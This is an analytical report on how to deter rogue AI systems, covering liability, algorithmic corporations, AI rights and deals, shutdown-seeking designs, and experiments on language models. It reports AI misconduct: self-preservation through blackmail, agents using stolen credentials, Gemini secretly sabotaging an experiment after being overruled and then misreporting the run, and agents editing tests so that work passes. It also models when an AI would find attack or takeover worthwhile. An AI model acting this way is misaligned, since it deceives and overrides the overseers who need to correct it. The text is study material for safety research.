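Michael Vermeer examined more drastic options for fighting a rogue AI that had spread around the world in a 2025 RAND study. They included damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions and shutting down large parts of the internet. Such measures could do enormous harm to the people they were meant to protect, and might still miss some copies of the AI.

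Network shutdowns are poor threats because they also harm the country that carries them out. Suppose shutting down a country's networks would do its government 500 units of harm. An AI that planned to do 100 units of harm could reasonably expect the government to leave the networks running. The threat becomes believable only when the expected harm from an attack approaches 500, so it gives an AI little reason to avoid lesser attacks. Nuclear retaliation has the same weakness against limited attacks, but a network shutdown would hurt the retaliator's own hospitals and banks.

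The attacker also has to understand a cut-off as a punishment for it to deter future attacks. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one of them concluded that a service it had been using was probably overloaded and decided to wait for the service to recover.

### Identifiers for AI agents

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI systems identifiers, which would work somewhat like vehicle number plates. A website or a victim could use an agent's identifier to find out which system it was dealing with and whom to contact. This would raise the chance of identifying the people responsible. If OpenAI's agents had carried reliable identifiers, Hugging Face might have known on 13 July whom to call.

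But the agents got into Hugging Face partly by using other people's login credentials. An identifier that an agent can drop or steal may point to an innocent person, as a forged clue can in an investigation of human hackers. Arbel and colleagues also say that identifiers address only thin identity. Knowing which company's agent did something does not show which of its many copies shared the goal behind it.

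After one Hugging Face agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began attaching digital signatures to their messages so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent, however, seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Agents can evidently maintain separate identities when it helps them, but they might not do so if it allowed others to punish them.

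### Making developers and users pay

Liability is most useful where developers and users can foresee the harm and prevent it.

Suppose a company sees agents misbehaving in a test, as OpenAI did in June. Stopping the test would cost it 2. Continuing carries a 5 per cent chance of an intrusion that would cost it 30 in repairs and lost reputation, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 and the company continues. If a court would add 50 in damages, the expected loss rises to 0.05 × 80 = 4 and the company does better to stop. The damages change the company's decision without anyone having to work out what the agents wanted or which of them was to blame.

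Liability deters a company less when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a catastrophe than for a large accident. Liability also does little to stop an agent that hides its plans from a careful owner. Arbel and colleagues give this as their main reason for wanting incentives that act on the AI itself.

A company that expects to be sued over an incident may also keep quiet about it, as a government might hide the theft of a bomb if it expected to be punished for it. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. METR's investigators say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their editorial decisions. Courts could reduce the problem by imposing lower damages on companies that report an incident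 promptly and much higher damages on companies that conceal one.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a secure digital certificate to be legally valid. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs.

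The certificate would provide thin identity by linking every authorised action to the human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop over time. AIs need resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal, and they would hold them through A-corps. A manager that gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals could lose the resources, so it would have a reason to choose and monitor its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Those that survived would tend to pursue consistent goals, and a court could hinder those goals by taking their property.

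In the deterrence inequality, an A-corp gives its AIs a C that a court can reach. It also raises V, the value of refraining, because AIs that obey the law can keep and use their property. The AIs don't need to be conscious or care about the law for this to work. The court also doesn't have to decide how many agents are in a swarm, since it deals with whatever group controls the property.

The threat is limited by what the A-corp owns. In the base case, C has to reach about 63 to deter an attack, so an A-corp with property worth 20 would still attack. A government could require larger reserves or insurance, but no reserve would cover a catastrophe. Selection may also be too slow, because a badly run A-corp could do great damage before it went bankrupt.

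An escaped AI that wanted to avoid punishment would not join. It would have no reason to carry an identifier, its developer might no longer control it, and it could keep its resources outside any A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and discuss legal mandates. A mandate could bind the companies an escaped AI would have to deal with, even though it could not compel the AI itself. If cloud providers and banks refused to serve agents without a valid certificate, an escaped AI would find it harder to get computing power and money, and anyone who secretly supplied them would risk prosecution.

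This would combine denial with pressure on accomplices, and it could work even on an AI that no punishment would deter. Its success would depend on how hard the certificates were to steal. On 10 July, an OpenAI agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

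## Whether an AI's interest in surviving makes it deterrable

If no punishment could deter an AI, people would have to rely on denial and on pressure against whoever supplies it. But an AI with a goal usually has a reason to keep running, which seems to give it something to lose. The hopeful argument built on this has four steps:

1. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running.
2. The AI therefore has something to lose.
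3. Humans can credibly threaten to take it away by shutting the AI down.
4. Humans can therefore deter the AI.

### Why an AI might want to keep running

The first step comes mainly from two writers. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would have basic drives, such as protecting itself, preserving its goals and acquiring resources. In 2012 Bostrom proposed a more general thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims, including staying in operation, are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, an AI whose goal is to cure cancer will probably fail if somebody switches it off halfway.

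Instrumental self-preservation means trying to stay in operation in order to achieve some other goal. It requires only that the AI have a goal and some understanding of what would stop it from reaching that goal. The AI does not need to be conscious or fear death.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds that this reasoning needs substantial extra assumptions to show that a dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. An AI may have several goals, and staying in operation may serve one while conflicting with another. For example, an AI would accept shutdown if it valued the extra progress it expected to make against cancer by resisting at 30, but counted overriding people's wishes as a loss of 40. Predicting its choice therefore requires knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each one.

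Thorstad also points out that a catastrophe would make many goals much harder to achieve. An AI that cared about human welfare would have a reason to let people stop it if it were about to cause one. Anyone who concludes that an AI would resist even then has to assume that it gives human welfare no weight or cares more about its other goals.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley seems to strengthen the case that an AI would resist shutdown. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its own off-switch will prevent shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running. Discussing the theorem, Thorstad distinguishes preferences that hold in general from preferences that depend on a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running, but lose that preference when somebody asks it to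 stop.

These criticisms weaken the hopeful argument less than they seem to. People have no need to threaten an AI that stops when asked. The AIs they would want to deter are less likely to stop when asked, so the argument's first step may hold more often for them than for AIs in general. But the criticisms do show that knowing an AI has a goal is not enough to work out how much it would lose by stopping.

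### When the goal can survive the AI

If an AI wants to keep running only to achieve a goal, its loss from shutdown is the value of the goal multiplied by how much shutdown lowers the chance of achieving it. Suppose an AI values its goal at 200 and has a 70 per cent chance of achieving it if it keeps running. The table uses the resulting loss as C and takes the other values from the base case.

| What happens after the attack | Chance that the goal is still achieved | C | Left side | Choice |
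|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans shut the AI down and nobody continues its work | 10% | 120 | 50 − 86 − 5 = −41 | Refrains |
| A successor with the same goal replaces it | 65% | 10 | 50 − 7 − 5 = +38 | Attacks |
| Humans shut it down, but its plan no longer needs it | 70% | 0 | 50 − 0 − 5 = +45 | Attacks |
| Humans retrain it to work against the goal | 0% | 140 | 50 − 101 − 5 = −56 | Refrains |

An AI may value its survival in itself, or only because running helps it achieve a goal. The threat of shutdown deters the first kind of AI. It has almost no effect on the second if a successor, such as a copy, would pursue the same goal, or if the attack itself achieves it. For example, if an AI wants to publish a secret, shutting it down afterwards takes nothing from it.

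A threat against such an AI therefore has to target its goal. Humans would need to know what that goal is, and a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users do not want, has a reason to hide it. Humans also share some of the goals an AI might have. If an AI cared only about curing cancer, the most effective threat would be to abandon cancer research, and the AI would have good reason to doubt that anyone would do that.

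### An AI that expects shutdown anyway

The third step of the hopeful argument is its strongest, at least for an AI running on its owner's computers, because the owner has both the means and the legal right to shut it down. But *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the owner would do so even if the AI behaved well. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. A misaligned AI can therefore expect its owner to replace or retrain it sooner or later. It has good reason to believe the threat of shutdown, but no assurance that behaving well will prevent it.

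They model the result as a game between two players, humans and AIs, in which each can attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes shutting down, retraining or taking total control of AIs, and an attack by AIs includes anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
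| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is therefore better for AIs whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

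The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, and they acknowledge that other models are possible. Suppose humans had a second-strike capability that cut the AIs' payoff from a surprise attack to 2,000. AIs that expected peace would then prefer it, since 3,000 is more than 2,000. AIs that expected an attack would still attack, since 1,000 is more than nothing. Even a reliable ability to retaliate would not be enough unless the AIs were also assured that humans would not attack them.

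A court could threaten to punish an AI for hacking, but the threat gives the AI no added reason to refrain if it expects its owner to delete it anyway. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the economist George Stigler's argument that capital punishment leaves no room for marginal deterrence.

Suppose that in the base case the AI would lose 100 from shutdown and expects its owner to shut it down with probability q even if it behaves. Refraining is then worth −100q, while attacking is still worth −27, so the AI attacks once q exceeds 0.27. This assumes that an AI that attacks and avoids punishment also avoids the shutdown it would otherwise have faced. If it still faced that risk, it would attack only if q exceeded 0.375.

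Making punishment certain would help deter the AI but might not be enough. If humans were sure to identify the AI and shut it down, attacking would be worth 50 − 100 − 5 = −55, so the AI would still attack if q exceeded 0.55. Humans could not deter it then by raising C if it had nothing else to lose.

A small risk of shutdown can be enough to make a takeover worthwhile for an AI that faces the risk repeatedly. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives the example of an AI that gains one unit of reward at each step and has a 1 per cent chance of being shut down each time. It values each step's reward 1 per cent less than the one before. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI, whereas taking over and removing the risk is worth 99 units minus any loss from the takeover itself. The AI would therefore take over if that loss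 were less than about 49 units.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the AI would need a chance of success above about 51 per cent to prefer takeover, even if there were no other penalty for trying. The result also depends on the AI being far-sighted. If it valued each step's reward 10 per cent less than the one before, cooperating would be worth about 9.2 units. A takeover that was certain to succeed and carried no penalty would be worth only 9, because the AI gives up one step's reward to carry it out.

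There may also be more room for marginal deterrence than Salib and Goldstein suggest. A developer could store its retired models and promise to consider running them again, but permanently delete any that had attacked someone. If an AI counted ordinary retirement as a loss of 20 and deletion as a loss of 100, refraining would be worth −20 even if retirement were certain, which is better than the −27 for attacking. The AI would refrain, provided it believed the developer and cared about the chance of running again.

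### Promising not to shut it down

A more direct remedy would be a legal right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that protects AIs from the worst treatment but still lets humans make them work mostly for human goals. In their example, an AI then gets a payoff of 1,500 by obeying humans who exploit it and 1,000 by fighting them. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI therefore obeys, and neither side attacks.

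This peace breaks down under slightly different assumptions. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy both sides. Humans would have to transfer more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could have had by leaving it alone.

An AI would also have reason to doubt that its legal right would last. Humans give something up with every improvement in its treatment, so they are always tempted to reverse it. If they expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they can still win. An AI that foresees this gains little assurance from the law.

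### Giving an AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract in which both sides agreed not to attack would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a breach. But a court could enforce an ordinary trade, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals.

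Each such trade is worth 3 to each side in their model. A surprise attack gains the attacker 5,000 but ends the trading, which could otherwise continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, so peace is worth more than conquest and each side has a reason to keep its promises.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that an AI values later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If the AI values each trade 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 and never reaches 5,000. A 0.1 per cent chance at each trade that humans will abolish the rights has the same effect. For peace to be the better choice in this model, the discount and the risk must add up to less than about 0.06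 per cent per trade.

Even with unlimited trade, an AI that expects an attack does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1,000 if it attacks and zero if it doesn't. For rights to keep the peace, each side must therefore also believe that the other intends to keep it. Salib and Goldstein think that passing a law granting these rights could be a costly signal of human intentions, and that repeated trade would build trust.

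They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. In one randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on countries found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. This evidence supports the general idea, but a country cannot copy its trading partner's workforce, as an AI might one day be able to do.

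In the deterrence inequality, rights raise V, the value of refraining. Suppose an AI values being shut down at −100, faces a 50 per cent chance of shutdown even if it behaves, and would gain 60 from trade if it survived. Refraining is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 60 = −20, which is better than the −27 from attacking. Without the trade, refraining would be worth −50 and the AI would attack.

Rights also make punishment useful again, which is the aim of the algorithmic corporation too. Besides taking an AI's property, a court could ban it from some kinds of business, as a professional body can ban a dishonest lawyer. The court could also set penalties in proportion to the offence, which would restore marginal deterrence.

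### Whether rights would make AIs too powerful

An AI could use its property to buy computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was strong enough to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. They accept that the later conflict might be much harder for humans to win. This could happen if rights helped a moderately powerful AI grow so strong that it no longer feared humans or gained from trading with them.

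Their reply depends on the assumption that conflict is otherwise almost certain. Suppose that without rights there is a 90 per cent chance of conflict and humans would lose half of such conflicts, so the chance of defeat is 45 per cent. Suppose also that rights would cut the chance of an early conflict to 5 per cent but create a 10 per cent chance that an AI at peace would later become unbeatable and attack. Rights would then reduce the chance of defeat to about 12 per cent (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1). But if the chance of conflict without rights were only 20 per cent, the chance of defeat without rights would be 10 per cent, and rights would increase it slightly.

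To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the AI escape control, because such offences may do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs general rights to reproduce, improve themselves and keep their affairs private.

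### AIs too strong to need trade

Trade can restrain an AI only while humans have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans will still have something to offer once AIs can do every job better than people, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still gains by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

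An AI might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason, if robots would need advanced computer chips that it could put to better use. Humans do not need these chips to live, but they do need energy. If the AI was short of energy, it would do better to take theirs and let them starve than to employ them.

Comparative advantage also does not show that an AI would gain more from trade than from conquest. An AI might gain 10 a year from employing people and 1,000 at once from seizing their land and power stations. Peace is the better choice for the AI only if the gains from trade are large or it would lose a lot in a war.

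Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI that gained nothing from trade and could defeat humanity with almost no risk or loss. To ensure that an AI would stand to lose from a war, they suggest developing methods for shutting down dangerous AIs, even if the methods sometimes fail. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI seized power. Losing that production might hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people. This is deterrence by punishment again, but it threatens the AI's means of achieving its goal rather than its survival. A false alarm would cripple chip production needlessly.

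### Deals compared with threats

A developer can offer an AI a reward without waiting for new laws. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith suggests giving AIs limited resources or freedom to pursue what they want, ways to protest their conditions, and a way to refuse work. He treats Anthropic's decision to let its Claude models end some conversations as an early step of this kind.

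Short-term rewards are cheaper and easier to make believable, but the ambitions that might lead an AI to seize power are probably long-term. Long-term rewards would address those ambitions more directly but are harder to guarantee. An AI also has reason to doubt any offer, because developers often test AIs with invented situations.

A strong AI might take the reward by force instead of earning it, so Carlsmith is most hopeful about deals with earlier, weaker systems that are not well placed to seize power. He does not rule out deals with stronger ones, since they may have few good opportunities to rebel, or their goals may be only partly misaligned.

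Rewards have an advantage over threats when an AI already expects the worst, because they can still improve its prospects. But they depend on detection almost as much as threats do. Suppose punishment has no effect on an AI (C = 0), and its developer gives it a reward W unless it is identified as an attacker. If the chance of identification is 90 per cent, attacking is worth 45 + 0.1W and refraining is worth W, so any reward above 50 is enough. If the chance is 10 per cent, attacking is worth 45 + 0.9W, so the reward has to exceed 450. The developer also has to reward every AI that refrains, including those that would never have attacked, whereas it has to carry out a threat only when deterrence fails.

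There are also moral reasons to prefer rewards. Some AIs may be moral patients, beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. A developer that created such an AI, gave it no way to leave and threatened it into working would be treating it in a way most people would condemn if it were human. It would be worse still to threaten an AI with punishment for goals its makers had given it by mistake. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI developers should avoid both creating dangerous unaligned systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

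Carlsmith thinks developers should be very wary of punishing failed attempts at rebellion, for practical as well as moral reasons. If humans and powerful AIs got used to threatening each other, both could suffer terribly when someone felt bound to carry out a threat. Switching off a dangerous AI to stop it from doing harm is different, because it can be justified even if it deters nobody.

### Designs that remove the fear of shutdown

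Many safety researchers would rather build an AI that doesn't mind shutdown than one that fears it. If they succeed, the threat of shutdown will not deter the AI from attacking, though its owner can still shut it down.

An AI that is indifferent to its own survival may still be unsafe to switch off. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) proposes an AI that values its own operation exactly as much as that operation contributes to its final goal. Such an AI would have no extra attachment to survival, but it would still have an instrumental reason to resist shutdown if it could achieve its goal only by staying on. Mao acknowledges that the design does not prevent an AI from deceiving people to further its final goal.

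Simon Goldstein and another philosopher, Pamela Robinson, go further in a 2025 paper on AIs that seek their own shutdown. They suggest ensuring that an AI with dangerous abilities can reach its own off-switch, and offering access to the switch as a reward for useful work. Such an AI would not need to survive to achieve its goal, and a dangerously capable one would ideally shut itself down before doing any harm.

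Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes an AI whose first goal is to switch itself off and whose second goal, if it can't, is to help people. The AI is held behind two barriers, one inside the other. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, with the off-switch just beyond it, and the outer barrier is as strong as possible. A weak AI can't reach the switch, so it does its work. An AI with dangerous abilities breaks through the inner barrier and presses the switch. For example, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down when it visits, so that gaining free access to the internet would let it switch itself off.

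Conitzer shows that the design would prevent dangerous AIs if four assumptions held:

- Any AI with dangerous abilities would first have passed through a weaker stage at which it could already reach the switch.
- Developers would test an AI at that stage before building a stronger one.
- That AI would press the switch immediately.
- Developers would then stop making stronger AIs.

He calls these assumptions rather strong. The last may be the hardest to satisfy, because a company whose AI keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner barrier and try again.

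An AI that wants to be shut down may also cause harm to bring it about. It could destroy the computers it runs on and much else besides. It might build other AIs to stop anyone from restarting it. It could also attack people so that they would shut it down, like a terrorist who wants retaliation. Suppose an AI values shutdown at 50 and gains nothing else from an attack. With the usual chances of identification and retaliation, the attack is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 50 − 5 = +31, so the AI attacks. If it could shut itself down by pressing a switch, with no downside, it would get the full 50 and have no reason to hurt anyone.

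The danger is therefore greatest when an AI cannot reach the switch but can still do serious harm. Conitzer's inner barrier deliberately keeps weaker AIs away from the switch, so its designers would have to anticipate every harmful way of provoking a shutdown and make sure that each was harder than reaching the switch.

In principle, a developer could threaten to leave an AI running if it wants to be shut down. Before an attack, refusing to shut it down might give it a reason to do useful work, but after an attack the threat would not be believable, because carrying it out would mean leaving a dangerous AI running.

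## Experiments on deterring language models

Researchers can already test how language models respond to threats, though so far mostly in invented situations. The best-known test was designed to see whether a model would commit blackmail to avoid being replaced, not to study deterrence. Later researchers added audits and warnings to the scenario.

### The blackmail test

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic had each model oversee email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers made gentler options look hopeless. For example, the executive's colleagues had already failed to change his mind, and the rest of the board was out of reach. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but it could send emails without approval.

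The researchers tested 16 models, running each version of the scenario 100 times per model. In the main version, the model also had the goal of promoting American interests, which its replacement would not share. In another version, the replacement had the same goals as the model. In a third, the model was safe from replacement but disagreed with the company's new direction, and could leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm. The table gives the results for five of the models.

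| Model | Blackmail: replacement with different goals | Blackmail: replacement with the same goals | Leak: no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 44% |

As the theory of instrumental self-preservation predicts, GPT-4.1 did not commit blackmail when its replacement had the same goals. Claude Opus 4 usually did, which fits the theory less well. Models sometimes distrusted the claim that the replacement shared their goals, and sometimes asserted that self-preservation was critical. The leaks show that models could misbehave without being threatened. When the researchers removed both the threat and the disagreement over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

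These rates are now out of date, and they did not measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

In one variation, the researchers added plain instructions, with no threat attached, not to endanger anyone, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. Its rate of leaking fell from 96 to 75 per cent in a version that also threatened it with replacement. Researchers studying threats therefore have to show that threats do more than such instructions alone.

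### When the model thought the situation was real

In another variation, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before it acted. It called the situation an evaluation in 64.8 per cent of 500 runs and real in 21.4 per cent, and reached no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs it called real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those it called an evaluation.

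The model may have behaved better because it believed it was being tested, in which case tests understate the danger. The experiment does not establish this, because the researchers did not assign the belief at random; the model reached its own verdict in each run. Closer attention to how contrived the emails were, for example, may have led the model both to call a run an evaluation and to refuse. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

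### Telling the model about an audit

*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a study from the International Conference on Machine Learning, adapted the blackmail scenario to test deterrence. Its prompts gave the probability of an audit as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.95. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell in all three models, by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models discussed the probability more in their reasoning.

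In the deterrence inequality, an audit raises *a*, the chance that the attacker is identified. But the model in this scenario already faces replacement, so threatening to shut it down would add no deterrent. An audit could still make blackmail less likely to work by exposing it in time for someone to intervene.

Suppose staying in operation is worth 100 to a model and replacement is worth 0. Blackmail has a 50% chance of working unless an audit exposes it, and attempting it subtracts 5. If the chance of an audit is *p*, blackmail is worth 50(1 − *p*) − 5, which is positive until *p* reaches 0.9. With these values, a model that acted only to stay in operation would blackmail the executive at every probability in the study except 0.95. If warnings of a lower probability also reduce blackmail, something else must be affecting the model's behavior, such as another expected loss or the suggestion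 that blackmail is forbidden.

The study also compared the audits with a condition that told the models the scenario was a behavioural evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4's harmful behaviour fell as far as it did under a high chance of an audit, DeepSeek-R1's fell partly, and Claude Opus 4's hardly changed. Mentioning an audit may therefore have worked on Sonnet 4 mainly by suggesting a test. That explanation is less convincing for Opus 4. The Opus 4 finding also casts doubt on the obvious reading of Anthropic's result, that believing it was being tested restrained the model. If that were so, telling it about a test should have had a large effect.

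The researchers told models that harmful behaviour would lead to layoffs on the engineering team or the deactivation of other copies of the agent. The models generally acknowledged these consequences, but their harmful behaviour did not consistently change. The researchers concluded that self-preservation outweighed the harm to others, though the models may also have doubted that the harm would happen. Either way, the result does not support threatening an AI's copies to restrain it.

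Threats aimed at the model itself may work better. In a comment on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a reader who had tried various warnings in the same scenario recalled that threats such as termination for breaking the rules were broadly more successful across models. This is an informal recollection. The models also used a channel for raising concerns when it seemed likely to get results, for instance because it triggered an immediate review. Such a channel raises V, the value of refraining, by giving the model an alternative to both blackmail and accepting replacement. In that experiment, which covered ten models, the best measure cut the rate of blackmail from 38.7 to 0.85 per cent.

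### Why newer models are harder to study

Many newer models no longer commit blackmail in this scenario. In 2026, independent researchers ran Anthropic's published scenarios on 22 models from nine developers, collecting about 7,000 responses. They told some models that a compliance team would review their actions, and others that no human would. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of runs, whichever instruction they were given.

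Some other models still misbehaved often, and monitoring had uneven effects on them. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 24 percentage points lower when it expected a review than when it expected none, but it was still 71 per cent, while a plain safety instruction reduced it to 9 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94 per cent of runs with monitoring and 98 per cent without. In the scenario with confidential documents, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked them in 87 per cent of runs when told nobody was watching, 65 per cent when told it was being monitored, and 54 per cent when the prompt mentioned neither. The difference between 65 and 54 per cent could be chance, but it is no evidence that the warning helped.

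A model may score zero because its developers trained it to behave well more generally, or because it recognises the scenario, which has been public since 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identified it as a test. Reading the other models' reasoning cannot rule out that they did too, because, as Alexa Pan points out, some recent Anthropic models can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it.

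An experiment also cannot show whether a threat deters a model if the model never misbehaves without the threat. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had a similar problem when it reused the blackmail and espionage scenarios to test a way of making models reason more carefully about ethics. The models did not misbehave even without the new method, so the study could not measure any benefit. It called for harder and less public scenarios.

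In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they describe other failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, the model is a research agent in an AI laboratory. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's capacity for introspection, and the project leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly in one run. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though many did so openly.

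In one transcript, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the staff, who would probably restart it, so it had to "intervene subtly". It secretly disabled the change, reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. The risk of being noticed changed its method, much as better defences can lead a terrorist group to switch to suicide attacks. Researchers who counted only open defiance would have recorded this as a success for deterrence.

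Twenty runs per model give only rough estimates. Eleven covert cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 74 per cent, and a model with none could still have a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its output mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of the 20 runs. It concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so mentioning a possible test did not reliably prevent concealment.

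### Auditors and fines in ordinary work

Researchers observe more misbehaviour when they give models everyday tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. An agent could therefore pass all five only by violating the specification or editing the tests, which it had been told to leave unchanged. Ozer and Nti also told some agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file.

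| Model | Cheated with no auditor | Cheated with an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

Two Claude models never cheated. Across the five models in the original plan, the auditor's effect was not statistically significant. The researchers found the differences between models in later, exploratory analysis, and they added Kimi and Gemini after the main experiment.

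The researchers threatened the agents with shutdown to put pressure on them, but the threat made no difference to how often they cheated. Repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent among the three originally planned models that cheated. An agent desperate to survive should also have responded to the shutdown threat, unless it did not believe the threat.

The models' statements about punishment did not reliably predict what restrained them. In a separate set of hypothetical dilemmas, DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes cited the risk of being caught when refusing, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave moral reasons and never mentioned that risk. But in the programming tasks, the auditor affected GPT-5.6 Sol and had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen.

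The most effective measure was guidance that contained no threat. Ozer and Nti told the agents that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models then cheated in any of 280 attempts, so much of the earlier cheating was probably a response to conflicting instructions. The guidance also raised V, because an agent could now fail a test without failing the task.

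An experiment with fines gives the clearest sign of cost-benefit reasoning. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 models to choose a supplier for an office purchase. A regulation required an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. If the fine is $2,400, breaking the rule is cheaper on average unless an audit is certain, but a fine of $7,200 makes complying cheaper once the chance of an audit is above one in three.

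Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed this logic closely. It always complied when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. When the prompt added the small fine and described an audit as unlikely, it complied only 34 per cent of the time, because the rule had become something it could pay to break. When the fine was large and an audit likely, it always complied again. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with or without the small fine, as if the rule were binding.

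This result is better evidence that a model can calculate than that it can be deterred. The company would pay the fine, so Gemini was weighing a loss to its employer, not to itself. If an agent does this for its owner, a larger penalty for the company can change what the agent does, which fits the argument for liability. However, other pressures could override the calculation. When the regulation was worded as information rather than a command and enforcement was weak, an employee's mention of an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9 per cent or less.

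### Resistance to shutdown

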